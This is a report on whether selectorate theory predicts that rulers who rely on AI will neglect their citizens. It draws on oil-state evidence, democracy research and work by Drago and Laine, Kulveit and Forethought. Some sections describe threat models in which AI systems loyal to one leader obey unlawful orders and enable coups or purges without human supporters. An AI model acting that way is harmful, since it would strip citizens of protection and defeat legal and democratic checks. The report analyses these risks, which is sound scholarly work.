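# Objections to applying selectorate theory to advanced AI

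## What does selectorate theory say, and why do people apply it to AI?

Selectorate theory is a political science theory of how leaders stay in power. It explains what a government does for its people mainly by how many people have a say in choosing the leader and how many of them the leader needs to stay in power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith retold it for general readers in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011). More recently, some writers on AI have used the theory, or similar reasoning, to argue that rulers who rely on AI for their revenue, armies and administration will stop serving the public.

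Selectorate theory assumes that leaders want first to stay in power and, once that is secure, to control as much of the government's money as they can. It assumes that kindness and ideology don't motivate them. In this account, a leader builds hospitals because the people who keep her in office would otherwise support someone else, or because healthy people pay more tax.

### Coalitions and what they cost

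In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (2008, usually cited as 2009), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith divide a country into four nested groups. The residents, N, are everyone who lives there. The selectorate, S, consists of the people who have a say in choosing the leader and could join the winning coalition. The winning coalition, W, consists of the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The innermost group is the leader.

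The sizes of the selectorate (S) and the winning coalition (W) differ greatly between countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give some standard cases in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*. Under a directly elected president, the selectorate is effectively all adults, and half of them are enough to win, so W = S/2. A prime minister in a Westminster-type parliament needs half the voters in half the districts, so W = S/4. A junta or a monarchy usually has a small selectorate and a winning coalition of officers or aristocrats. Because the theory uses sizes instead of labels like "democracy" and "dictatorship", it can also compare one dictatorship with another.

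Leaders hold their coalition together with two sorts of reward. Public goods, such as public health, courts and free speech, reach everyone in the country. Private goods, such as cash or government contracts, go only to members of the winning coalition. In the model, a unit of public goods costs the same however many of the people enjoying it are essential supporters, but cash has to be paid to each supporter, so private goods cost more as the coalition grows. A leader with ten essential supporters can make all ten rich for very little, while a leader with ten million gets more support for the same money from decent roads and courts than from cash payments. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the example of defence spending, which they say large-coalition governments use mostly to protect the country, while small-coalition governments care more about padded contracts for cronies and luxuries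 for officers than about an army that can fight.

### The budget and the challenger

In the 2008 model the government has two sources of revenue. It taxes its N residents at rate r, and each of them produces φ(g), an amount that rises with the level of public goods, g, because healthy, informed and mobile people get more done. It also has free resources, R, which means revenue that hardly depends on citizens' work, such as oil rents or foreign aid. Out of this the leader buys public goods at price p and gives each of her W supporters private goods worth z. Her budget constraint is:

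R + N·r·φ(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

A leader's discretionary resources are whatever she does not have to spend. She can use them as she likes, and they also protect her in a bad year. Public goods cost money but also raise tax revenue, so a leader who relies on taxes has some reason to provide them even if her supporters are indifferent. She no longer has that reason if citizens' work yields nothing to tax.

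A challenger who wants to replace the incumbent leader has to win over at least one member of her coalition. For his first period in office, he can offer to spend the whole budget on whatever mix of public and private goods a coalition of size W likes best. He can't credibly promise a defector a place in his coalition after that. Each leader has personal likes and dislikes, called affinities, among the S members of the selectorate, and nobody knows the challenger's until he is in office. He will then rebuild his coalition from the W people he likes best, and a defector has only a W/S chance of being one of them. This is a commitment problem: nobody can rely on a promise when the person who made it will later gain by breaking it and cannot be punished. The incumbent has already rebuilt her coalition this way, so her supporters can expect private goods for as long as she stays in office.

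This produces what the theory calls the loyalty norm, supporters' reluctance to defect because a new leader might later drop them from the coalition. When W = S/2, the norm is weak, because a defector has an even chance of a lasting place and most of the rewards are public goods they would receive anyway. With ten supporters drawn from a selectorate of 20,000, a defector gets one period of large rewards, then has a 1,999 in 2,000 chance of receiving only the public goods everyone gets. The incumbent can therefore give supporters far less than the challenger offers and still keep them. This is why leaders prefer a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate. New leaders in such a system are less secure, because their supporters don't yet know who will stay in the coalition.

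### A worked example

The calculation below shows how much less she can pay. It is original to this report and applies the 2008 equations to a case that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith do not compute.

Suppose citizens' work yields nothing, so that N·r·φ(g) = 0 and revenue is R alone, and suppose nobody threatens a revolution. As in the paper's own examples, a supporter values public goods at √g and private goods at √z, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Let δ be the weight people put on the next period compared with this one. The incumbent keeps her coalition if

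√g + K·√z ≥ the value of the challenger's best one-period offer, where K = (1 − δW/S)/(1 − δ).

K expresses the loyalty norm as a number. It is the factor by which supporters mark up private goods from the incumbent, who can keep paying them, when they compare her with a challenger who cannot promise to. If the whole selectorate were in the coalition, K would equal 1 and she would have to spend all her revenue to match him. The cheapest mix that satisfies the condition costs her (W + p)/(W + pK²) of revenue, and W/(W + pK²) of that spending goes to public goods. With δ = 0.9, p = 100 and S = 20,000:

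| Winning coalition (W) | K | Share of revenue the leader must spend | Share of that spending on public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 78% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 11% | 10% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1% | 0.1% |

About 60% of all revenue goes to public goods when the coalition has 10,000 members, but only about one part in 90,000 does when it has ten. Each member of the coalition of ten receives about sixty times as much in private goods as each member of the larger one, and the leader still keeps 99% of the revenue.

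Citizens contribute nothing to revenue in any row of the table, yet they do well in the top row. So in the model, a ruler whose income doesn't depend on citizens still provides for them as long as she needs the support of a large share of them to stay in office. Citizens lose out when the coalition shrinks, and most of the loss occurs as it falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The loss doesn't depend much on the selectorate staying large. If S fell to 20 along with W = 10, the leader would have to spend nearly 4% of revenue instead of 1%, but nearly all of it would still go to private goods. The exact percentages depend on the chosen values of p and δ, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for any real country.

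### Free resources and revolt

The 2008 paper's addition to the theory was that free resources do a separate harm once revolution is possible. Some public goods, such as a free press, freedom of assembly and open government, also help citizens organise against a ruler. The authors elsewhere call these coordination goods. In the model, a rebellion is more likely to succeed when a leader provides more of them.

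A leader who fears a revolt can expand public goods to make people less willing to rebel, or cut the coordination goods they need to organise. Cutting coordination goods damages the economy and reduces tax revenue, which hurts a leader who depends on taxes much more than one who depends on oil. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical example, leaders with coalitions below 39 face no credible revolt because the public is too disorganised, and those with coalitions above 662 face none because the public is content enough. Between those sizes, a leader prefers to cut coordination goods if her coalition is smaller than 494 and to expand public goods if it is larger. Their simulations suggest that extra free resources typically widen the range of coalition sizes at which leaders prefer to cut. The cuts also make it easier for a leader to shrink her coalition, so a country with a small coalition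 and a lot of free resources tends to drift further from democracy.

### The argument about AI

Put in the theory's terms, the case for worrying about AI has three steps:

1. Revenue from AI acts like free resources. It reaches the government whether or not ordinary people are healthy, educated or free.
2. AI replaces soldiers and officials, the people who carry out a ruler's orders and can refuse to.
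3. The winning coalition therefore shrinks, since the ruler no longer needs those people's support.

Few authors lay out the argument this way. Most argue from oil states, coups or the history of democracy and defend only some of its steps, so putting their arguments in terms of W and R usually requires interpretation.

The claim about revenue has the most defenders. In their essay series The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI able to replace human labour removes the incentive for states and large companies to invest in people. They think these actors care about people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can affect who keeps power through votes or credible threats. Schools, roads, courts and free speech exist, in their view, in large part because they make a population more productive. They liken AI to oil rather than the steam engine because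 it takes immense capital to develop, a few companies and states will control it, and whoever collects the income can do without the population.

They draw comparisons with the rentier state, which lives mainly on such income instead of taxing its citizens' work, and with the resource curse, the disputed claim that resource wealth tends to worsen a country's growth, welfare or politics. They propose, as a warning sign that the intelligence curse is taking hold, that other states' revenue begins to depend on AI companies the way oil states' revenue depends on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of the rich countries in the OECD in 2022.

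In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine refer to selectorate theory indirectly, by quoting the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Eibl and Hertog list Bueno de Mesquita and Smith among the modellers who expect oil-rich rulers to neglect their people, and contrast them with an older school that expects such rulers to buy the people off with welfare. Oil states provide examples of both. Drago and Laine also acknowledge that cultures and institutions change slowly, and that incentives don't guarantee outcomes. They still expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, because AI keeps improving, does not run out, and does not need people to manage it.

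Jan Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state without any sudden takeover, as AI outcompetes them in one function after another. States respond to citizens partly because they depend on them to pay taxes, staff the security forces and run the legal system. Earlier technology mostly made people more capable, but AI could replace them, which would strengthen the state while making it less dependent on people. Kulveit and colleagues also use the example of rentier states to argue that once AI produces much of the output, and hence much of the tax revenue, a government has less reason to develop its people's abilities. Nobody has to plan this, whereas selectorate theory attributes every policy to a calculating leader.

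A paper on taxing AI, *Position* (2026), takes the same claim about revenue and draws a practical conclusion from it: governments should pass such taxes now, while they still have a motive to look after their citizens. (It also puts most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman in abject poverty, which is wrong and makes the analogy look tidier than it is.)

Replacing soldiers and officials with AI matters because rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes this argument most directly. Military and government leaders could replace their human staff with AI systems loyal only to them, and would then need no human supporters for a coup. In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), von Knebel argues from history that rulers extended the vote partly because they needed mass armies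 and educated workers, and that automation removes both needs. Von Knebel ranks the automation of labour and rising inequality as greater dangers than automated armies and cheaper repression.

Stronger machinery of government may not always favour the ruler. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn equally of a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AI to watch and control its people, and an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy to private actors with powerful AI. In the second case, the ruler would control little, so the ruler's coalition would not be the main problem.

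The claim that the coalition itself shrinks is the one that belongs to selectorate theory proper. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) states it most plainly, in a short passage. Dictators have needed a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, but they no longer need one if AI that follows their commands can do that work. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* adds that after a successful coup, the new ruler could replace even the loyal supporters who carried it out. Drago and Laine write in *The Intelligence Curse* that the "keys to power" might come to run entirely through land, capital, resources and control over AI. Popular accounts of selectorate theory use the same phrase for the members of the winning coalition.

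People apply the theory to AI by name, but mostly in forum comments and blog posts, often drawing on *The Dictator's Handbook*. They usually reason that a government funds schools and hospitals when it needs skilled workers to tax, and has no reason to when its wealth comes from a mine. An anonymous web essay with the same title as the book is more careful. It argues that anything that makes a small coalition cheaper to maintain, such as better surveillance or propaganda, pushes a country towards autocracy. But it adds that the theory alone cannot predict which AI future arrives, because much depends on whether a few people own the technology or everyone can use it.

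Replacing a leader's staff shrinks her coalition less directly than short versions of the AI argument suggest. In the 2008 model, the size of the winning coalition (W) is a feature of a country's institutions, and a leader cannot simply choose a lower number. Her own supporters have reason to oppose a cut. Each would gain from a smaller coalition if he stayed in it, but none can be sure that he would, and the loss from being dropped outweighs the gain from staying. A leader who wants a purge therefore has to present it as already done. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the example of Saddam Hussein, who in July 1979, days after becoming president of Iraq, read out the names of 68 supposed plotters at a meeting of the country's leading figures. Armed guards took the accused from the room one by one, and those who remained cheered. The AI argument is most persuasive here, because Saddam still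 needed the guards, while a ruler with obedient machines could carry out the purge without them.

In an elected government the gap is wider. The winning coalition is about a quarter or a half of the voters. Automating the army and the civil service does not change how many votes a leader needs to win, but it does change what happens to a leader who loses the vote and refuses to leave.

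## Would democratic institutions, legitimacy and rival elites still constrain rulers?

In selectorate theory, voters belong to the winning coalition (W) because, under electoral rules, a leader needs their votes to stay in office. Pensioners, students and unemployed people pay little tax on work, but their votes count as much as anyone else's. If AI made everyone's labour worthless, an elected leader would still need as many votes as before, so losing the tax revenue from labour would not by itself shrink W.

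Zershaaneh Qureshi raised a version of this objection with Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, in an interview for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling major global problems. Qureshi was questioning the claim that governments will neglect people they cannot tax, and neither of them mentioned selectorate theory. Pensioners are an imperfect test of that claim, since most of them used to work and pay tax. But the objection is stronger within selectorate theory, which does not measure coalitions by what their members produce. *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, scores the size of the winning coalition (W) on whether the government is non-military, whether people compete for the top office, whether that office is open to outsiders, and whether parties compete, so a country could automate every job and keep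 the same score.

Their data on how long leaders last support the same conclusion. For leaders with small coalitions, extra non-tax revenue worth 10% of GDP cut the risk of losing office by about half. For leaders with the largest coalitions, it made no detectable difference. But nearly all democracies have taxed their citizens' work, so this result can't show what would happen in a democracy that no longer needed to.

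As the worked example showed, a leader with no tax revenue still provides for the public if her coalition is large enough. Anyone who argues that AI revenue would lead rulers to neglect the public therefore also has to explain how the rules that make voters essential would change, or why nobody would enforce them.

Hadshar argues that a government that cancelled an election today would risk strikes, economic damage and perhaps a revolt. Once machines do the work and the fighting, people might still be upset, but she asks why that would matter to the government. On this view, electoral rules make voters essential, and voters' productivity helps protect those rules.

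Hadshar thinks elections are more likely to continue but stop mattering than to be cancelled. Party insiders would choose the candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards big technology companies. Voters would elect whoever offered the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment. In the theory's terms, the insiders have become essential too. Yet the voters in this scenario get rich, roughly as the theory predicts when a leader still needs millions of votes, though they lose their say over everything else.

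### How coalitions change size

Selectorate theory explains changes in the size of the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate (S) starting from what each group wants. Leaders want a small W and a large S. People outside the coalition receive only public goods, so they want W to be large, both in absolute terms and as a share of S. Coalition members want a small S, because it makes them harder to replace, but a larger W affects them in two ways. It shrinks each member's share of private goods, but it also forces the leader to spend more of her revenue on keeping supporters. The first effect is stronger until the coalition reaches a certain size, and the second is stronger after that, so members do worst in coalitions of middling size.

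Without a threat of revolt, any change that one group wants is one that another group opposes because it would hurt them. A threat of revolt can break this deadlock. A leader who buys off the public with more public goods has to spend on two groups with different demands, since her coalition still wants private goods. Enlarging the coalition brings these demands together, so the leader, her supporters and the outsiders can all prefer it. If she restricts coordination goods instead, she has to compensate her supporters with more private goods, which makes them more willing to accept a smaller coalition.

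Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, tested this account on about 7,300 country-years from 162 countries. They scored coalition size from 0 to 1, using experts' ratings of how independent the election authority and opposition parties were, what barriers parties faced, and whether power passed by inheritance or within an army or ruling party. They estimated each leader's yearly risk of a coup or a revolution from factors such as protests, economic growth, time in office and any fatal chronic illness. Then they compared those risks with the change in coalition size from the year before to two years after.

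A coup risk that was ten percentage points higher was associated with a coalition smaller by about 4% of the scale, which fits the idea that leaders purge when they fear their own supporters. A revolution risk that was ten percentage points higher was associated with a coalition larger by about 1.4% of the scale. Actual coups and revolutions had no consistent effect once the analysis allowed the effect to vary with coalition size.

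Large coalitions were the most stable. Over three years, the unexplained change in coalition size was typically around 10% of the scale for a country that started at 0.4 and about 3% for one that started at 0.8. The largest coalitions changed little even when leaders faced a high risk of losing office.

The estimated risks are a rough proxy for what leaders feared. Leaving aside fixed differences between countries, the factors explain less than 10% of the variation in coups and revolutions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect poor predictions because leaders head off the threats they can see, but a poor model would also predict poorly.

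The stability of large coalitions counts against the AI argument. The findings about revolt support it, because cheap surveillance and automated police would give leaders less to fear from the public and so less reason to widen their coalitions. That would mainly affect countries that are not yet democratic. According to related research cited by Bullock and colleagues, a large manufacturing workforce makes mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, which strengthens the public against autocratic elites.

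Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy and gives more weight to the need for soldiers and workers. But von Knebel notes that AI could also increase that fear if autonomous weapons become widely available outside government.

### How long democracies last

Rich democracies have a good record of survival. In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) used data on 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 to ask whether wealth and democracy go together because development makes countries more likely to become democratic or because it makes existing democracies more likely to survive. As Bueno de Mesquita and Smith summarise the result, democracy became permanent once a country was rich enough, while poorer countries kept moving in and out of it. They think their own theory explains why, since members of a coalition above a certain size no longer gain from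 making it smaller.

Economists have since argued over the statistical link between income and democracy. The link disappears in data from the second half of the twentieth century after allowing for fixed differences between countries, but it reappears in data that go back to the mid-nineteenth century.

More recent evidence is less comforting. *How Democracies Prevail* (Boese et al., 2021) divides democratic survival into two stages, avoiding a decline and stopping one before democracy breaks down. According to von Knebel's account of the findings, economic development helps only with the first. Once a decline has begun, only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown, and 36 have broken down since the early 1990s.

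*Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview with the political scientist José Kaire (2026), gives the latest figures from V-Dem, a project that measures democracy around the world. About 41% of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more authoritarian, 92 countries are autocracies, and democracy has fallen back to levels last seen in 1978. Because the 41% is a share of people, a few very populous countries can change it a lot. But the findings of Boese and colleagues suggest that if a country's democracy is already declining when automation arrives, getting richer may not save it.

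It is also unclear whether the older evidence would apply to an economy run by AI. In the countries these studies cover, a high income per head usually meant that people were productive, but AI could make a country rich without that. Wealth may have protected democracy because comfortable voters had more to lose from upheaval, in which case AI wealth could also protect it if voters received a share. But if wealth protected democracy because governments needed skilled workers and their taxes, AI wealth would not. Comfortable voters and governments that need skilled workers have gone together almost everywhere outside the oil states, so data on income and democratic survival cannot separate their effects.

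Von Knebel expects democratic institutions to offer less protection, because democracies lasted through practical advantages over dictatorships and AI could erode those advantages. Von Knebel cites an estimate that becoming democratic raises GDP per head by about 20%. Democracies have also won a disproportionate share of their wars and handled information better than centralised states such as the Soviet Union. Von Knebel thinks this last advantage is the most likely to vanish, because AI could process the information that overwhelmed Soviet planners.

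Elites would have more to lose from democracy as well. In the research von Knebel reviews, the rich accept democracy more readily when inequality is low and when they can move their capital to avoid high taxes. AI could increase inequality, and if data centres and computing power turn out to be as hard to move as oil wells, their owners couldn't easily avoid those taxes.

Von Knebel's paper reviews other people's research and acknowledges that the samples are often small. It explains why democracies have outperformed dictatorships over many decades better than how a particular elected leader would take power away from voters. A democracy could lose that advantage over its rivals and still hold elections.

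### Legitimacy

Rulers need people to obey them, and people obey more readily when they consider a ruler legitimate, meaning entitled to rule. A president who lost an election and refused to leave would need generals, judges and tax officials to keep cooperating, and some would refuse because they considered the orders unlawful. The basic selectorate model explains loyalty by what supporters expect to receive and doesn't treat legitimacy as a separate motive. Rulers may therefore face limits that the sizes of W and S don't capture.

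Those limits may not survive automation. Bullock and colleagues borrow the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which the state and society are each strong enough to check the other. They argue that free institutions do not necessarily enforce themselves and depend on social and technological conditions that can change. Democracies have adapted before, for instance by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining as industrial workers became better able to organise. One condition they discuss is the character of officials, whom the public expects to weigh moral considerations, take personal responsibility and stay loyal to the public interest. It is unclear whether AI systems would do the same. A court also cannot punish an AI system as it would a person, so the fear of prosecution might not stop the system from carrying out an unlawful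 order.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* gives the most direct reply to the argument from legitimacy. It argues that AI staff built to be loyal to one person would obey whether or not anyone thought that person entitled to rule. Strikes and civil disobedience might also lose their force, because machines could do the strikers' work.

Forethought does not expect AI systems to put a leader's orders above the law by default. It expects pressure to make them follow the law, especially in government and the armed forces. But leaders have an interest in systems that obey them first, and haste or rivalry with other countries could help them get such systems. Legitimacy could still restrain a ruler if AI systems refuse unlawful orders. Whether they do will depend largely on the rules people adopt while human officials can still refuse such orders themselves.

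People also have moral reasons for giving everyone a vote, whatever they contribute to the economy. Hadshar accepts this in the interview with 80,000 Hours, but she doesn't think it protects people securely, because only a minority of the world's people live in democracies and public opinion could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read. Qureshi thought it more plausible that opinion would change slowly, as a later generation of leaders wonders why it should listen to people who produce nothing. Both scenarios are conjectures. Hadshar's more practical concern is that citizens living on state handouts would depend on the government's good intentions and would have no labour to withhold if those intentions changed.

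### Rival elites

When one group takes all the power, rival politicians, judges, legislators and most companies lose along with ordinary citizens, and they have more means of resisting. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar gives this as one reason why power might stay distributed by default. Those who have power in a democracy, including voters, civil society and the media, will try hard to keep it if they can tell what is going on. Ordinary regulation might be enough to spread the gains from automation and prevent misuse.

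Some of her other reasons concern the technology. AI may turn out less powerful than many expect, or improve without giving any one developer a lasting lead. Someone planning to seize power might also hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on them. Hadshar adds that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, though work by Boese and colleagues suggests that gradual decline is a danger even where coups are rare. She still considers extreme concentration of power likely enough to be very concerning.

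Hadshar mainly doubts whether elites would notice in time. Checks and balances developed to work at human speed. Wars and mass unemployment would compete for attention, and a deal that permanently shut other people out of power might look like ordinary corruption. Some elites who owned capital might also become so rich that they accepted losing political influence. Hadshar points out that elites already fail to act together on risks that threaten all of them. Slower progress would help, because if manual work stays hard to automate for a while, manual workers could gain bargaining power and use it to strengthen institutions.

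Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that institutions for sharing power in a dictatorship work only when the dictator's allies can credibly threaten to rebel. The forum essay *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* makes a similar argument about democracies. It describes civil society, the rule of law and political parties as a "protective belt" whose strength depends on citizens' leverage over those in power, such as their ability to strike or refuse to fight. If both arguments are right, a parliament or court could keep all its formal powers after AI had removed the ruler's reason to respect them.

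AI may also give a ruler new allies. Kaire gives the example of China, where one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees the AI sector. The state has promoted AI companies that share Xi's priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. If the new technology elite owes its success to the leader, it could become another base of support and weaken the party's established elites. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this will go. In selectorate terms, a new elite would give the leader more people to choose from, making each existing supporter easier to replace.

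Even strong elites may do little for the public. Kaire studied dictators who opened their economies to trade and private business. Where party officials and officers were strong, they feared that newcomers would dilute their influence, and leaders reassured them by cracking down on the opposition. In about half of all autocracies, human rights abuses rose after liberalisation. Similarly, in the worked example, making ten supporters harder to replace raised what the leader paid them but did almost nothing for the public.

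Forethought hopes that powerful people will support strong safeguards against coups now, while none of them can be sure of ending up in power, and will then keep each other in check. Such an agreement could stop one person from taking control, but voters would benefit only if it also covered the rules that make their votes count, such as who runs elections and who can stand in them.

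## Do oil states show what AI wealth would do, and could that wealth be shared?

The AI argument relies heavily on the example of oil states, but their record supports only part of it. Since the 1970s, oil has helped dictators stay in power, but it hasn't reliably left people sick or uneducated. It also seems to do little harm where democracy is already well established.

### Free resources and dictatorship

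Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested their 2008 model's prediction that small-coalition leaders with plenty of free resources (R) cut coordination goods when revolt threatens. They measured free resources by oil exports and foreign aid as shares of GDP. Their index of coordination goods combined a civil liberties score, radios per head, the number of general strikes, and whether government tax revenue figures were available. They treated the threat of revolt as rising when protests, riots, strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions were more common than five years earlier.

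The data on coordination goods cover 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. In countries with the smallest coalitions and a rising threat, extra oil or aid worth 10% of GDP was followed five years later by a fall in coordination goods of about a fifth of a standard deviation. In countries with the largest coalitions, it made no detectable difference. Another test measured the size of the winning coalition (W) in 134 countries between 1962 and 1999. When the threat was rising, oil exports worth 10% of GDP shrank small coalitions by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale moves in steps of 0.25, so this is roughly equivalent to one country in twelve dropping a single step.

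These effects are modest, and one result doesn't fit the theory well. According to the model, free resources should not affect coordination goods when there is no threat of revolt. Yet the estimated effect of oil was at least as large when the threat was falling as when it was rising, although oil and aid together had no significant effect. Rulers with oil may restrict the press whether or not they fear a revolt. If so, better surveillance would not persuade them to stop. The measures are also rough. General strikes count as a sign of both freedom and threat, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call their measure of threat primitive.

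They add in a note that health doesn't depend on free resources as strongly as coordination goods do. This matters because people who apply the theory to AI usually worry about schools and hospitals. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, found a similar split in countries that made major resource discoveries after 1950. Income and education rose and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions got worse.

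Many other studies find worse health and education in resource-rich countries. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, think the usual method exaggerates the harm. Most of these studies compare oil states with countries that have the same income per head. But oil raises that income, so they are comparing a country that struck oil with one that became rich by other means. It would be fairer to compare the oil state with the same country without oil.

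### The dispute over timing

Even the link between oil and dictatorship is disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 to follow individual countries as their resource wealth rose and fell, and found no long-run tendency for that wealth to make countries less democratic. Of the 53 countries they identified as reliant on resources, they thought only eight might have suffered a resource curse.

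Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the years before the late 1970s. No country produced much oil before 1918, and for decades afterwards a few international companies kept most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s governments seized the companies' assets or forced new contracts on them. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

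| Period | Yearly chance of becoming democratic, without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Andersen and Ross also object to comparing oil states only with their own past. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries democratised much more, so the oil states' gains are weak evidence against an oil curse.

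They have the stronger argument about recent decades, but the effect they find is not large. They estimate that oil explains about 4.5% of the changes in democracy scores within authoritarian oil states after the mid-1980s. They also say the data on nationalisation are too poor to prove that it was the cause.

If they are right about the cause, it matters who receives the income from AI. Private companies earn most of it today, as they earned most oil income before the 1970s. Until a government captures that income, a country could have very profitable AI companies while its ruler had few free resources. The companies would have political power, which is a different danger from the one the theory describes.

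### Why oil states differ

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s onwards. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Neither ruler depended on a large coalition, so coalition size explains little of the gap.

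Eibl and Hertog attribute the broad welfare provision in some oil states to the threat of revolt. They agree with selectorate theory that a ruler with oil will normally enrich a small circle and neglect everyone else. But they think a ruler will spend on welfare when an organised movement with mass support tries to take over the central government, because welfare can draw people away from the movement and oil makes welfare easy to afford.

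Oman's history illustrates this. Sultan Said had oil revenue from the mid-1960s, but his 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." By 1970 a left-wing rebellion in the south was threatening to spread across the country, and that year Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing. Oman had three schools at the time and 68 by 1973. Qaboos also kept spending heavily on the army, and he had defeated the rebels by 1976.

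Eibl and Hertog compared oil states that faced such movements with a weighted mix of countries that did not. Over the following 15 years, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher in the states that had faced a threat. Separatist movements had no consistent effect, and neither did threats to governments without oil. The enrolment figure is based on only nine threatened oil states. The pattern held for left-wing movements but not for religious or fascist ones. The pattern also disappeared when they replaced oil with other minerals or foreign aid, though these bring in much less money. The finding may therefore not apply to every kind of free resource.

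Eibl and Hertog's results are compatible with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's prediction about coordination goods, because physical repression also rose after these threats. A ruler can build clinics while banning newspapers. Oman's citizens gained a great deal but still had no power to remove the sultan.

Norwegians share in their country's oil wealth and still have the vote. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine put Norway's oil fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. They credit this outcome to the institutions Norway had before it found oil. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, working courts and little corruption. This fits selectorate theory, since Norway's leaders already needed a large coalition to stay in power. Norway is weaker evidence about full automation, because most Norwegians still work and the state collects most of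 its revenue from sources other than oil.

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared each of 12 countries with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no oil shock. On average, democracy scores ended up 8% lower than they would otherwise have been. India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, showed no significant change. The study's main test begins at the peak of discoveries, when new finds start to decline, although Drago and Laine describe it as a study of what happens after a country discovers oil. Masi and Ricciuti suggest that rulers then tighten their control over the remaining oil. That motive would be weaker with AI because AI doesn't run out.

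Two unaffected democracies are a small sample, but the United States and Canada also fit the pattern. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* notes that both stayed democratic while resource booms helped make them industrial powers. It suggests that the political curse may exist only in certain periods and places.

### Drago and Laine's replies

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine accept that Norway and Oman escaped the worst of the resource curse but doubt that many countries could do the same with AI. Few states are as democratic and free of corruption as Norway, and few become so in preparation for a windfall. This is a good reason to worry about autocracies that acquire AI revenue. It applies less to the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, because the winning coalition there is already large and the danger is that it will shrink.

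Oman's example doesn't reassure them either, since a ruler who made concessions under threat can return to repression once the threat has passed. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare to be more durable, because taking it away gives the opposition something to rally around. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's account, concessions may even grow, because a leader who expands coordination goods may face stronger demands next time. Gulf monarchies are now testing how much they can withdraw. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) surveyed Qataris about which subsidies and kinds of state spending they would most want to keep.

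Drago and Laine's most damaging reply is that AI would weaken the threat of revolt. Surveillance could expose nearly every plot, and cheap autonomous drones could make an armed uprising hopeless. If so, a ruler would have less reason to grant welfare and less to fear from withdrawing it. Eibl and Hertog's evidence would then support the pessimists, because it shows that rulers with oil tend to give little when nobody threatens them.

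### Where AI differs from oil

Oil states tend to become more democratic when their oil runs out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores were about 9 percentage points higher relative to the trend among oil producers, and about 13 points higher in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while pro-democracy protests increased and elections became more competitive. The prospect of running out also gives oil states a reason to develop other industries, and therefore to invest in their people. AI revenue might never decline in this way.

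Other differences are less discouraging.

| How AI differs from oil | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| It doesn't run out | Bad for the public, because rulers may never need to tax people's work again |
| It can replace soldiers, police and officials | Bad for the public, because oil rulers still need people to enforce their orders |
| Much of the industry is in an established democracy | Good for Americans while their votes still decide who governs, but little help to people elsewhere |
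| Companies receive most of the income | Mixed, because rulers get fewer free resources but companies gain power |
| It could make public services much cheaper | Good for the public, unless the coalition is very small |

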